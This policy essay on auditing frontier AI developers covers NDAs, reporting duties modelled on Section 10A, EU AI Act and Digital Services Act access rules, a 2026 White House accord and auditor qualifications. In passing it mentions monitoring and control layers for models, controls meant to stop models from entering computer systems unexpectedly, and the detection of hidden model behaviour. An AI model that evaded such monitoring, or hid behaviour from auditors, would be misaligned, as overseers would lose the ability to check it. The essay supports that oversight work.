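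Financial auditors have clearer duties. Under Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act at a listed company must generally tell its managers and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the matter is serious enough and managers don't fix it, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the commission the report. The law also shields the auditor from private lawsuits over the report's contents. EU law similarly requires auditors of banks, insurers and listed companies to report serious breaches to supervisors, and a report made in good faith does not breach any contractual duty of secrecy.

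A rule like Section 10A for AI would make staff more careful about what they tell auditors, which is a fair objection because auditors depend on frank conversation. However, Section 10A covers only serious matters and gives the company several chances to act before the regulator is told. An engineer who admits that a monitor failed for a weekend would have little to fear if managers repaired the monitor and corrected any false statements. If they refused, the auditor could go to the regulator without first paying a lawyer to interpret the NDA.

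### Confidential access under European law

The EU's AI Act is the best evidence that a law can replace an NDA. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including the Commission, national authorities and these experts, to protect trade secrets. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. The developer doesn't negotiate these terms and can't add a $1 million penalty. The secrecy rules have exceptions so that they can't prevent inspections, audits or criminal proceedings.

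The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to bringing in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a company that searches properly but finds nobody suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories pass available reports from these evaluators to the Commission's AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so an NDA can keep an evaluator's findings from the regulator.

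The code is firmer about testing after a model's release. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar safe harbour, but without a deadline.

The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms in the EU, goes further than either. The largest platforms must undergo a yearly independent audit. They choose and pay the auditor, as in Illinois, and may remove confidential information from the published report. But they must give regulators the complete version and explain each removal. In the example of the skipped tests, a European regulator could read the removed paragraph and judge whether the reason for removing it was good. The law also requires auditors to keep what they learn confidential, but only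 in ways that don't impair the audit. Illinois auditors would benefit from a similar provision, which their state's law lacks.

The same law gives researchers access to platforms' internal data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the project concerns a systemic risk. The researcher must also be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure and agree to publish the results free of charge. The regulator then sends the request to the platform. A platform that is worried about its trade secrets can object within 15 days, but it has to propose another way of providing the data. The regulator then decides, weighing the trade secret against the need for the information, as an official does under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling on credit scores.

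This arrangement stops a company from picking its own examiner, but it would be hard to copy for AI models. Researchers have to explain in advance what data they need, whereas METR's investigators learned what to ask for only after several days at OpenAI. A list of recommended videos is also much less valuable to a thief than a frontier model's weights. The arrangement could work better for records such as incident logs and test results.

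### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord describes four layers of control for frontier models. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

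The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as formalising industry self-regulation and referring vaguely to possible future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start".

The companies agreed to dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, they will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

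The auditor's task is unclear. In September the outside auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked, but in December the White House wrote of hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could check controls once a year by reading documents in a secure room for a few weeks, while monitoring models requires continuing access to new versions and incident records, and a much longer NDA.

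The standards due by 31 January are minimum internal standards for the companies' controls, including controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They will give auditors something to measure a company against, though the companies will have hired their auditors up to a month before the standards exist. The published commitments do not say that the standards will cover the auditors' qualifications, their access or who may read their findings. The companies have separately agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and could take up those questions at the meetings.

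The accord names only the board committee as a reader of the auditor's report. None of its four layers includes a public version or a copy for the government, so each company's contract with its auditor will determine whether outsiders learn anything. OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of its commitments, and the pilots do provide for some public reports. Another company could hire an auditor under an NDA that covers every finding without breaking the accord.

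### Who should choose the examiners

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Another developer could commission a thorough examination, and both would have met the same commitment. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work.

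Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules on auditors, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones, and its author has an interest in that too. The objection is still sound, because New York City let employers decide for themselves whether its audit law applied to them, and that experience gives little reason to trust companies with undefined duties.

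Some White House officials and AI executives worry that the existing specialists are too close to the companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI researchers have always been a small community, and people who have worked at a developer are often the best judges of its models.

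A ban on such ties could leave the work to accountants who know how to test a company's controls but can't detect hidden behavior in a model. Desai herself writes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything. Illinois has a more practical rule, which requires the audit report to list the people involved and any conflicts of interest. That list would presumably include a marriage to a board member, and readers could decide how much it mattered.

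Other states are trying to regulate the auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, new California laws will create standards and a public registry, and bar unregistered people from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia is studying a licensing system. The coalition campaigns for such laws and made suggestions on the wording of the Illinois bill. A registry can exclude incompetent firms, but a developer could still choose the most lenient firm on it.

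### Whether a legal duty makes NDAs unnecessary

Even when the law compels a company to open its systems, an NDA still serves a purpose if the developer hires a private auditor. Without one, the auditor might be free to reveal anything that trade secret law didn't protect. Officials and the experts they appoint generally don't need an NDA, because the law can bind them to secrecy directly, as the AI Act does. Illinois set some of the contract's terms and left the rest to the developer and the auditor.

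| Subject | What SB 315 settles | What the contract still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary | Whether it can also interview staff and test models |
| Secrecy | The developer may require it for certain purposes | What counts as confidential, for how long, and who keeps the notes |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Whether the auditor may comment on the redactions |
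| Money | Payment can't depend on the result | The fee, and what the auditor owes after a leak |
| The auditor's secret tests | Nothing | Whether the developer may record them or train on them |
| Later clients | Nothing | How far the auditor may use what it learned |

A better statute could cover several items in the last column. It could give regulators the complete report, as the Digital Services Act does, and let auditors state publicly whether redactions affected their conclusions. It could also ensure that no NDA prevents an auditor from reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and bar developers from suing or dismissing an auditor for doing so. None of these provisions would make a trade secret public. The regulator would need good security, since a single office holding every developer's audit reports would attract spies. That risk is probably the best argument for the Illinois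 approach.

Legislators would do a poor job of settling the rest in advance. A sensible rule on the auditor's notes depends on whether the auditor is reading a safety policy or the code that trains a model. A fair limit on the auditor's later work depends on which secrets the auditor saw and how soon they will go out of date. These details belong in a contract, but the developer and auditor needn't start from the developer's draft. Illinois could publish a template NDA for audits before 2028, much as the federal court in Northern California publishes a model order for patent cases. A developer that wanted harsher terms would then have to explain why.
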